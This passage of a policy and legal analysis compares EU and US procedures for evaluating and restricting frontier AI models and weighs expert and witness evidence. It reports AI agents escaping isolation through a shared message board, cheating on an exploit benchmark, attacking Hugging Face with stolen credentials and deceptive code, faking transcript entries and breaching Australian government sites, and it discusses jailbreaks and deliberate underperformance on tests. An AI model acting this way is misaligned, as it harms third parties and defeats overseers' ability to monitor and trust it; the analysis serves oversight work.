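Whether the Act covers these incidents is also legally disputed, since the models were still being tested. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, argue that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A Commission spokesman replied that the Act applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's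 internal market. An official similarly told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules to testing itself but will apply them once a model gets out and affects the European market.

No court has ruled on the Commission's reading. If courts accept it, the Commission's authority over an incident will depend on technical facts about what the agent did and to whom.

### Who tests the model in Europe?

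Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's answers aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the panel. The AI Office must first consult the board of national representatives. Its staff can run the tests, or the Commission can appoint independent experts.

The AI Office will probably need the experts. It has around 125 employees for all its work, and Benifei and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told the news agency AFP that it needs more people with technical skills.

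The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August. They entitle the Commission to far more access than outside evaluators usually get by contract. It can demand access to the model's source code, its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it, and it can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so the company can't watch the tests and adjust the model to them.

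These powers respond to a weakness in outside testing. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, where METR warned that its set-up couldn't reliably catch a model that deliberately underperformed. Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, also wanted an explicit right to test a model both with and without its safeguards. The final text doesn't mention this, although the employee-level access might cover it. Uuk had also asked for an evaluation period that reflects the model's complexity and risk, but the regulation doesn't say how long an evaluation should last.

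A regulator's legal right to access a model is harder to use when another government forbids that access. AFP reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A developer could face a European fine for withholding a model and an American penalty for handing it over.

The regulation also requires the Commission to consider an expert's independence before appointing them, including whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, whether it has evaluated models for the Commission before, and whether it has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. The Commission does not have to exclude experts with such ties, so an evaluator that worked for OpenAI in the spring could test an OpenAI model in the autumn if the Commission judged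 it independent enough.

Uuk compared this with the rules at older regulators. The European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked in the drug industry within the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering the previous five years. He also objected that the draft overlooked research grants, free computing and seats on advisory boards. But he didn't want strict rules at once, because so few people can do this work, and proposed letting people come straight from AI companies until August 2028.

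The final text addresses some of his criticisms. Experts must declare their interests, as he had asked, though he had also wanted the declarations published. The Commission may end an appointment if serious doubts arise about an expert's independence, but he had wanted it to be required to do so. A developer can object to an expert, but the objection justifies dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. That is a much heavier burden of proof than the panel's "reason to suspect". The rule stops developers from delaying a test with weak objections, but it also lets an expert with a plausible conflict of interest stay.

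The Commission may also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without a selection procedure. The regulation doesn't bar a member who voted for an alert from then testing the model. Panel members may be the best people available, but someone who has already voted that a model looks dangerous isn't in the same position as someone who hasn't yet judged it.

### How much proof does a European order need?

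Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article sets no separate threshold for these harsher steps, which only have to be "necessary and appropriate", like every measure in the article. A court would probably expect stronger evidence for a recall than for a new safeguard, because EU measures have to be proportionate.

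Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one of these requests up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The developer can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Anthropic's June promises to the US government would fit this procedure fairly well, except that a European decision would put the terms in writing and make them enforceable.

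The implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures, which are temporary orders made before anyone has fully examined the disputed question. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find prima facie, meaning on first examination, that the developer has broken the Act.

That finding concerns the developer's conduct as well as the model's danger. If someone found a serious jailbreak after a developer had followed every rule, the Commission would still have to identify an infringement before it could act this way. It might argue that the developer had failed in its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. In a case like Fable 5, the Commission would have had to say which duty Anthropic had neglected, which Washington never had to do.

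The power has other weak points. The Commission can use it only before opening formal proceedings, a limit that Uuk called arbitrary when he read the draft. He also wanted the text to confirm that the power covers models already on sale, but the final wording still refers only to "preventing" a model from being made available, as one example among others. A developer might also argue that the power is unlawful. Articles 90 to 94 don't mention interim orders, and the Commission issued its regulation under two provisions that let it settle the details of evaluations and fining proceedings. EU law doesn't allow such regulations to add to the statute they implement. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only determines when it can do so.

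None of these standards covers how officials should interpret a test result. The Act doesn't specify how often a jailbreak has to work, how much help a model has to give an attacker, or what to do when two evaluators disagree. "Serious and substantiated" at least implies evidence that someone can inspect, so an evaluator's reputation alone would probably not be enough.

### The developer's right to reply

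*Article 94*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives developers the basic procedural rights set out in an older European Union product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Under that law, an authority must state the exact grounds for a decision and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

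A developer gets more protection against a fine than against a withdrawal, even though a withdrawal may cost the company more. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, about a week longer than a developer gets to contest a withdrawal. Developers can ask for more time. The reply can run to 50 pages plus supporting evidence.

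Under the implementing regulation, the developer also gets access to the Commission's case file only after the preliminary findings. It then receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly everything, but the developer's own employees can't. The rule protects rivals who have given the Commission confidential information. However, the engineers who know the model best may not be able to read a competitor's full test report, so an outside expert will have to find any flaws in it. Neither the engineers nor the outside experts can see the scientific panel's internal documents.

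If Anthropic had been in Brussels on 12 June, the Commission could still have acted that day, but it would have had to give the company a written statement of its exact grounds, an early hearing and a prompt review of the decision. The regulation lets a company submit written observations but gives it no right to question the people who ran the tests, and no access to the file at the emergency stage.

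### Voluntary testing and export letters in the United States

American officials have a voluntary procedure and a very forceful one, and little in between. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the president asked developers for access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A month earlier, while the White House was still considering the plan, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. She also doubted CAISI's independence because it describes itself as industry's main contact in the government.

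Thirty calendar days are about 21 working days, just over the 20 given as a common minimum in the evaluators' AEF-1 standard. But 30 days is a maximum, and a developer can offer less. Anthropic released Fable 5 one week after the order, so allowing the full 30 days from that date would have delayed the launch, although government testers had already worked on the model. A voluntary system also provides no remedy in the most difficult case, when a developer releases a model despite the testers' objections.

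Commerce's is-informed letter filled that gap in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department its export powers. The department's regulations list many goods and technologies that need a licence for certain destinations, and an is-informed letter can extend the requirement to an item not on the list. On the ground that Lutnick cited, officials must see an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence users. They can give the notice orally but must confirm it in writing within two working days.

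Officials have good reason to want such a tool, because buyers could stock up if a new control were announced months in advance. In August 2022 the department used letters of this kind to stop Nvidia from selling its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, as a stopgap until it published general rules that October. No general rule on access to AI models appears to have followed the Fable 5 letter.

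The regulations don't give the recipient a set period to reply before the requirement takes effect. The recipient can apply for a licence, and the department normally has up to 90 days to decide. The general appeal rules also let it ask the under secretary in charge of export controls to reconsider. In June the under secretary was Kessler, who had joined some of the calls with Anthropic and whose superior had sent the letter.

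### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Export law has covered software and technical data for decades, so officials didn't need a new legal theory to control a model. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a short comment, the export lawyer Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. Export controls exist for items like a capable model, which is useful to both soldiers and civilians. She argues that if officials think foreigners can use a jailbreak to get at dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

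Hoefer (2026) points out in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export rules assume one party transfers an identifiable item to another. But when a user abroad sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, the model's weights stay where they are. It is hard to say whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model or the ability itself.

The department's past position supports the critics. In a 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, it treated the sale of remote computing capacity as a service outside its export rules. The rule on "deemed exports" to foreigners inside the United States covers technology and source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not the compiled software that a computer runs. An ordinary Fable 5 customer receives neither the source code nor the weights. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed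 a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote use of controlled items under the statute, presumably because its supporters thought the statute didn't already cover it.

The government could answer that the text a model sends back might be controlled technology, for instance if it contained a working attack. The theory fits Anthropic's foreign employees better than its customers, because some of those employees see source code and technical details. A separate set of controls restricts Americans from supporting foreign military intelligence, and it covers services as well as goods. Those controls might have been a firmer basis for part of the order, but they would hardly justify cutting off every foreign customer, from a Canadian student to a British bank. Overall, the critics seem to have the stronger argument about customers, and the government about employees. The order's controls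 ended before any court ruled on either question.

Hoefer focuses more on what officials must show before they use this power, and he describes two standards. Under the first, officials ask whether a model gives an adversary something that isn't already available elsewhere. Anthropic's tests on weaker models would then be close to decisive for the results in Amazon's report. Under the second, a dangerous ability is enough by itself, and those tests are irrelevant. Much of the June argument can be read as a disagreement between people applying different standards, and the government had announced neither.

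Hoefer doesn't dismiss the second approach, because no one can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. But almost every leading model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. The second approach also takes less expertise, since officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do. Hoefer thinks agencies will lean towards it for this reason, whether or not it is the better policy. He thinks a published standard is still needed to connect CAISI's findings to particular restrictions.

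The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that normally governs how federal agencies make and defend decisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Agencies therefore don't have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, and people affected by an arbitrary decision lose the usual right to ask a court to strike it down. Congress had reasons for the exemption, since export controls involve secret intelligence and foreign policy, which judges know little about.

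A company can still claim that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it. The second claim is difficult to win because the company must show that the department plainly broke a clear limit in the statute. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court applied that test and refused to lift export restrictions on a Chinese clothing manufacturer. Reasonable lawyers disagree about whether a prompt from abroad is an export, so a developer in Anthropic's position might well fail the test even if its reading of the law were the better one.

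### What courts ask of agencies that rely on outside science

Outside export control, American courts check how agencies use science. The Supreme Court set out the two sides of its approach within three weeks in June 1983.

In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume nuclear waste in permanent underground storage would have no significant effect on the environment. An environmental group had objected that nobody could be sure of this. The Court found that the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty, explained why it thought the assumption reasonable for a limited purpose, and pointed to other estimates that erred on the side of caution. It held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own field "at the frontiers of science".

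An AI regulator would cite that phrase in every case. But the Court was deferring to an agency that had used its own expertise and explained its reasoning. A regulator that simply adopted an evaluator's conclusion would have a weaker claim to deference.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the government had dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Manufacturers planned to fit almost all of the cars with belts that drivers could detach, and the government doubted that these would save many lives. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary because officials had never considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed the benefits of the belts too quickly. Under the ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts support its choice. It can't justify a decision just by pointing to uncertainty,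 and courts won't accept better reasons that its lawyers supply later.

Under that standard, the Fable 5 letter would have been hard to defend. A court would have asked whether Commerce had considered Anthropic's point about weaker models, and whether a quick repair or a narrower restriction would have been enough. It would have judged the decision on the reasons and evidence the department had at the time, not on the explanations unnamed officials later gave reporters. Section 4821 keeps such questions out of court, but they would matter again if Congress created an ordinary licensing system for AI models.

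European judges don't redo the science either. They mostly look for obvious errors, and compensate by being strict about procedure. In the leading case, *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university had bought an electron microscope from Japan. It could import the microscope duty-free if nobody in the European Community made an equivalent. The Commission consulted a group of experts, who thought an equivalent was made there, and refused the exemption.

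The Court of Justice annulled that decision. Because the Commission had so much discretion, it had to examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons. It had done none of these properly. The record didn't show that the group's members knew enough about the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope, or that they had asked anyone who did. The Commission admitted that it always followed the group's opinion because it had no other source of information. The Court wouldn't accept this deference without evidence that the experts were competent to answer the question.

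The same point applies to AI. A team that excels at testing whether a model can break into computers may know little about testing whether it can help someone grow a virus. If the Commission withdrew a model based on that team's opinion about biology, the developer could rely on the microscope case to challenge the decision.

*Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002) dealt with the opposite problem, in which officials reject their own experts' advice. European farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and that the resistance would spread to people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that it posed no immediate risk to public health, but the EU's governments banned the additive, and Pfizer sued.

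The court held that officials may depart from expert advice if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the advice. They can act before harm is proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The governments won because they had relied on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports from other scientific bodies.

Suppose the Commission's appointed evaluator found a model's safeguards strong, but officials still wanted to withdraw the model because a rival company had reported a jailbreak. Under *Pfizer*, they could do so if they explained in technical terms why the rival's finding outweighed the evaluator's. Calling the rival a trusted partner wouldn't be enough. Officials with a few days and a small technical staff might find the technical explanation hard to write, and they would probably have to ask another outside expert for help.

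A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a withdrawal or an interim order, but either one stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The Court of Justice can also replace a fine set by the Commission with a lower or higher one.

| | EU: evaluation and measures | EU: interim order | US: access before release | US: is-informed letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A panel alert, a complaint or the Commission's own initiative | Urgent risk of serious damage to a protected public interest | The developer's consent | For military intelligence users, an "unacceptable risk" in Commerce's judgement |
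| Evidence required | "Serious and substantiated concern" for risk reduction; "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | A prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act | None | No published standard for test results |
| Time to reply | At least 10 working days before a measure and 21 days before a fine | None beforehand if too urgent; a hearing as soon as possible afterwards | No fixed right; access lasts up to 30 days | None before the order takes effect |
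| Who tests | The AI Office or experts whom the Commission appoints | No test required | Government testers, including CAISI | No test required |
| Review | Action for annulment; full review of fines | Prompt review by the Commission, then the courts | No binding decision to review | Reconsideration within Commerce; in court, mainly claims under the Constitution or about the limits of the department's powers |

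## What is lost when nobody with first-hand knowledge is questioned?

Neither the European nor the American rules give a developer the right to question the people who tested its model. Officials could question them, but no public account of the Fable 5 case mentions anyone doing so. The public accounts describe the Amazon researchers who typed the prompts only as having written a report.

Asking those researchers whether they had also tried the bypass on harder targets than the ones weaker models could handle might have settled a good part of the dispute. If they had tried and failed, Anthropic's claim that the bypass was narrow would have been much stronger. If they had succeeded but left out the results as too dangerous to circulate, officials had good reason to hurry. If they had never tried, someone could have run the test in an afternoon. Neither public summary of the report includes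 the answer.

Other questions are more routine. Three successful jailbreaks are more worrying if they took five attempts rather than five hundred, so an official would want to know about discarded runs. Testers sometimes change the settings partway through, for instance by allowing more retries, and then pool the results. A manager may have told them to stop after two days or to test only coding. The tester may think half the "successes" were marginal, while the colleague who wrote the summary counted them all. All of this can happen without dishonesty, because a summary has to leave things out.

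A good reporting template could ask for most of this in writing, but its designer has to guess in advance what will matter, whereas a questioner can follow up an odd answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an example from the outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, each a record of one AI agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen these and learned on their second visit that staff had searched for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way could make it look as if nearly every agent had joined the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used a shared message board, and the investigators' final estimate was that about 700 of roughly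 1,200 agents took part.

### When logs are better than memory

A witness would be the wrong source for many questions. Nobody watched 1,200 agents for five days or could have remembered what they all did. People forget, and they confuse what they saw with what they later heard from colleagues, while a log stays the same unless someone alters it. The employees who know most about a mistake may also have the most reason to describe it favorably.

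Watching a witness's face doesn't help much either. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of about 200 papers in 2006 and found that people could tell lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. How nervous or relaxed a witness seems may not show whether they are right. An official learns more from details that someone can check against the records, such as a date, a file name or the name of a colleague who was there. The official can get those almost as well by phone or email as in a hearing.

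People decide what to log, how long to keep it and which parts to send to an investigator. A log may show that a tester switched off a classifier at 3 p.m., but it seldom shows why, or what the tester thought of the results afterwards.

### How courts treat an expert's report

American courts have dealt with absent experts for decades in disputes over disability benefits. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), a man claimed benefits for a back injury, and he and his doctor testified. The government relied on written reports by other doctors, who had examined him but did not attend the hearing. The Supreme Court held that their reports could count as "substantial evidence", which means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. A court that finds substantial evidence leaves the agency's decision alone, even if the judges might have decided differently.

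The holding requires that the report's author be a licensed physician who examined the claimant, and that the report set out medical findings within the physician's area of competence. The claimant must also have had the right to subpoena the physician, meaning to compel them to attend and answer questions, and not have used it. Perales hadn't asked for a subpoena. The Supreme Court split six to three, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later quoted the holding in full.

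Lower courts have taken the conditions seriously. In OpenJurist's *Gullo v. Califano*, an appeals court faulted a decision that relied heavily on a doctor's report the claimant had no chance to rebut. In MassLegalServices' summary, *Browne V. Richardson*, a doctor had reviewed the medical file but had not examined the claimant or testified. The court called his report "hearsay based on hearsay" and held that it couldn't support a decision by itself. An expert who hasn't examined the claimant can still be useful when testifying in person. In *Perales*, such a medical adviser gave oral evidence, as the Social Security Administration's *SSR 71-53c* (1971) notes, and the claimant's lawyer could question him.

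An evaluator who tests a model is roughly like the examining doctor, while someone who reads the evaluator's report and gives an opinion on it is like the doctor in *Browne*. By that measure, the National Security Agency's opinion on 12 June and Moussouris's review were first-hand evidence only if the people behind them had tried Amazon's technique themselves.

The comparison with doctors makes AI evaluators look more reliable than they are, because doctors examine bad backs by long-established methods, while people who test AI models still disagree about theirs. The Court in *Perales* also worried about the cost of bringing doctors to more than 20,000 hearings a year. That concern hardly applies to AI models, since officials have decided only a handful of disputes about them. And Anthropic had no right to subpoena anyone before the export controls took effect, although that right did the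 most to make the procedure in *Perales* fair.

### An expert who keeps her data private

In *Biestek v. Berryhill*, the Supreme Court (2019) considered a case in which an expert testified at a hearing but wouldn't show her data. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had applied for disability benefits. A job-market expert testified about the jobs he could still do and how many of them existed, relying partly on her own surveys. According to Quimbee's *Biestek v. Berryhill*, Biestek's lawyer asked for the surveys and suggested that she remove the names, but the judge stepped in and said she didn't have to produce them. Biestek lost his claim for the years before he turned 50.

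Biestek asked the Supreme Court for a general rule that such testimony can never be substantial evidence if the expert refuses a request for the data. The Court declined, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a refusal only sometimes undermines the expert, and that a claimant can often test the expert's reasoning through cross-examination. She reasoned that the judge who saw the hearing is best placed to weigh the answers. The majority didn't decide whether the evidence was good enough in his own case, because he hadn't asked it to.

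Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought the Court should have decided that question and that the evidence was plainly too thin. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that, for all anyone could tell, the evidence "may have come out of a hat". He found no justification in the record for withholding the data. *Court rejects per se rule on cross-examination in Social Security disability cases* (Super, 2019) explains that Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented separately but agreed with much of his reasoning.

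The dissenters' objection applies with some force to AI testing. A good cross-examiner can find out whether an expert knows the field and how she collected her figures, but can't find an arithmetic mistake in a spreadsheet only the expert has seen. An evaluator may have a better excuse than Biestek's expert for withholding data, since a working exploit or a list of effective jailbreak prompts could do harm if it spread. But that risk is a reason to limit access to a few people under strict conditions, not to withhold the data from everyone.

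The two cases offer little support to an official who relies on a redacted test report from an absent author. In *Perales* the doctors were absent, but the claimant could read their findings and summon them. The expert in *Biestek* was there to answer questions, although the data were missing. On 12 June Anthropic could neither question the people who wrote Amazon's report nor read the government's full case.

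### The nuclear regulator's two tracks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, has had to decide which technical disputes need live questioning. For years it widely used trial-like hearings in which lawyers cross-examined experts. In *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), the commission concluded that most cases didn't need full trial procedures to produce an adequate record, and that these procedures too often made hearings long and expensive.

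Under the 2004 rules, most technical objections to a licence follow an informal procedure called subpart L. The parties submit written testimony, and a panel of judges with legal and technical expertise asks most of the questions. The parties can suggest questions, and the judges can allow cross-examination if they think it is needed for an adequate record. A federal appeals court accepted in 2004 that this procedure satisfied even the legal requirements for formal hearings. The other procedure, subpart G, is closer to a trial, with depositions (sworn interviews before the hearing) and cross-examination by the parties.

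Paragraph (d) of eCFR's *Selection of hearing procedures* (section 2.310 of the commission's rules) sets the test for moving a reactor licensing dispute to the formal track. The judges must find that they can't resolve the objection without deciding a factual question about a past activity, where an eyewitness's credibility is likely to be in dispute or where someone's motive or intent matters. The test applies to each objection separately, so one case can use both tracks. The difficulty of the science doesn't matter. If two metallurgists disagree about how fast a pipe will crack, their dispute stays on the informal track, but a dispute about whether an inspector looked at the pipe could go to the formal one.

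In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed abolishing this route. Its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) notes that nobody has used the route since 2004, and that judges on the informal track can allow cross-examination anyway. It adds that the commission prefers mainly written hearings for complex technical subjects because writing is more precise. The route was still in the rules in mid-July.

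Licensing disputes are mostly about the future, such as whether a reactor will be safe if the owner runs it for another twenty years, so twenty-two years without a single use is weak evidence that a technical regulator hardly ever needs eyewitnesses. When the commission accuses someone of breaking its rules, the dispute is usually about what that person did, and those enforcement cases go to the formal track automatically unless all parties agree otherwise. The March proposal would leave enforcement cases largely as they are. An AI regulator that investigates an escape or a concealed test result is doing work closer to the commission's enforcement than to its licensing.

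### Which AI disputes need a witness?

A dispute about what a model can do would usually stay on the informal track. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model can exploit a flaw, someone can run the test again. The exception is a claim that the model can't do something, because that claim depends on how hard the testers tried at the time. Their logs should show most of that effort, but the judges may want to ask the testers why they stopped.

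People can also retest whether a safeguard holds, as long as the safeguard stays the same. Once the developer changes it, nobody can repeat the original bypass without a copy of the old version. Anthropic put a new classifier in front of Fable 5 within three weeks. After that, anyone without access to the old safeguards had to rely on the records and recollections of people who had tested them. To avoid this problem, an agency should ask the developer to keep the old version.

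Incidents fit the commission's test best. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. Logs are the best evidence of what the agents did, but to decide between "ignored" and "missed", a court has to find out who saw which alert, how they interpreted it and whom they told. The employees' messages may answer some of these questions about knowledge and motive.

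Retesting can mostly settle whether a fix is adequate. But when a developer reports its own success rate, as Anthropic did with its figure of over 99%, there are also questions about how it got that figure. An engineer could say which variations on Amazon's technique the company had tried and whether it had left any out.

The Fable 5 case would have split between the tracks. The danger of the bypass was a question for written evidence and more tests. The government also complained of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness", and the two sides gave different accounts of how long officials had spent trying to persuade the company. Those are disputes between eyewitnesses about what people said and meant. A hearing would have taken far too long, since the decision was made in a day and the nuclear regulator expects most cases to take 8 to 14 months even under its streamlined proposal. Officials could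 still have telephoned Amazon's researchers that afternoon.

### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

The Hugging Face investigation shows what outsiders can and cannot learn from records. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but many found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They used it to work out ways to cheat on the test, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

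Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who was working for METR under contract. They worked as one team and wrote one report, so METR and Redwood don't corroborate each other. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The first visit was meant to be the only one, but they write that the later two greatly deepened their understanding.

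OpenAI gave the outside evaluators about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The evaluators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and got it several times. They also couldn't run the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it.

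Wijk and colleagues asked to speak to staff researchers who were investigating the incident, and spoke to nine of them in some depth about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had put the datasets together. Several researchers volunteered that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could help explain why they followed each other's instructions. The team was unlikely to learn either fact from a week of transcripts from July, but it had no mandate to pursue the possible link to training.

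OpenAI and the team had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had run its own investigation, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Nobody asked OpenAI's staff, on the investigators' behalf, who had noticed what before July. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, which it said began on 26 June because a model had first gained administrator access to the package store that day. The team had no remit to check this. These terms would have limited any investigator, not only METR, whose independence critics have attacked.

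OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It limited the team to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over a hundred. The investigators state under their own names that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so, but readers cannot check this.

The team acknowledges gaps in its evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but it says agents had gained administrator rights over the computers running the board by 19 July, so they could have deleted or changed messages before the copy was made. The team thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and over 7% contained faked entries, in which an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. The faked entries the team found were small experiments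 and easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

Even OpenAI, with its own systems, full records and staff, couldn't answer every question. It told the outside team that it couldn't reconstruct the time of every action with the time and computing power available. It could only estimate that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised messages in the package store. OpenAI was still investigating while the team was there, and it published a separate report that drew partly on the team's. The team hadn't seen that report beforehand or checked its claims, so agreement between the two reports is weaker support than it looks.

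The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did but poor evidence of what the company did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had also wanted outside researchers to trace such behaviour back to the training that produced it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, work that could take weeks or months.

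### What the Australian hearing added

Australian members of parliament had almost no technical evidence when they questioned OpenAI about its own conduct. Both houses had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). A month later, the prime minister revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into several Australian government websites. One agent had reached non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address.

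On 6 October the committee asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, why this had taken so long. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to the people affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't written. When asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

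No transcript of an agent's run would contain these answers. They explain what people at the company intended and gave the committee something to act on, since OpenAI had evidently lacked a rule about whom to tell and when. Kwon said OpenAI now tells people at once, even when its information is incomplete. He added that the week before, it had reported another Australian breach within 48 hours, a claim the state government concerned could confirm or deny.

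But Kwon wasn't really a fact witness. When he said "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation", he was a senior manager describing other people's reasons. The person who found the breach in August and the person who chose the email address could have said when they told their superiors and how their superiors responded. An engineer would probably have been more useful for establishing the facts than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had declined to appear and whose absence got more attention in the press.

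The committee also couldn't check what it heard. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. It would have been useful to ask how Anthropic searched them, because the Hugging Face investigators had found that their choice of search terms affected what they found. Although the committee could ask about a company's conduct, it would have needed someone with access to the transcripts to test the answer. METR and Redwood had that kind of access at OpenAI, but they had no authority to ask about the company's conduct.

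### Can a model be a witness?

Asking the model what happened would have been of little use, even if OpenAI had kept its research model running. The agents were closer to the events than any employee, but an agent's information about its own actions is in the text of that particular run, and a new copy of the model starts without it. If investigators give the new copy the old transcript, it is in the same position as any other reader, and if they don't, it may produce a fluent guess. The choice of copy also matters. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, yet about 500 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board didn't take part.

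People who lie to a court risk prosecution and losing their careers, but a model faces no such threat, and the developer controls its training and instructions. A model's answers also change with the wording of the question, so someone who wants a certain answer can keep rewording the question until the model gives it.

The investigators came close to trying this out. They had far too much text to read, so they used copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. Copies of Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. The first copy of Sol to review the submission didn't make clear that it was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first had, if anything,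 overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

The reasoning that agents write as they work is better evidence than anything a model produces afterwards. The team relied on it to conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. But the agents' reasoning included the false assumption that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, and many of them looked for ways to fake or delete entries. Investigators can partly make up for this by comparing a transcript with other records, such as the message board, or by rerunning the model under the same conditions to see whether it behaves the same way. However, a rerun only shows what the model tends to do, so it can't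 establish what one agent did in July.

Some gaps would remain even if the agents were honest. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents in two batches stopped at the same time, although OpenAI had started the batches at different times. Wijk and colleagues write that they don't know why. A time limit or a fault may have ended the runs, or someone at OpenAI may have noticed something and shut them down. The last possibility would matter a great deal to California's case, and whoever was on duty that night could probably say what happened.

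## Why do competent evaluators reach different answers about the same model?

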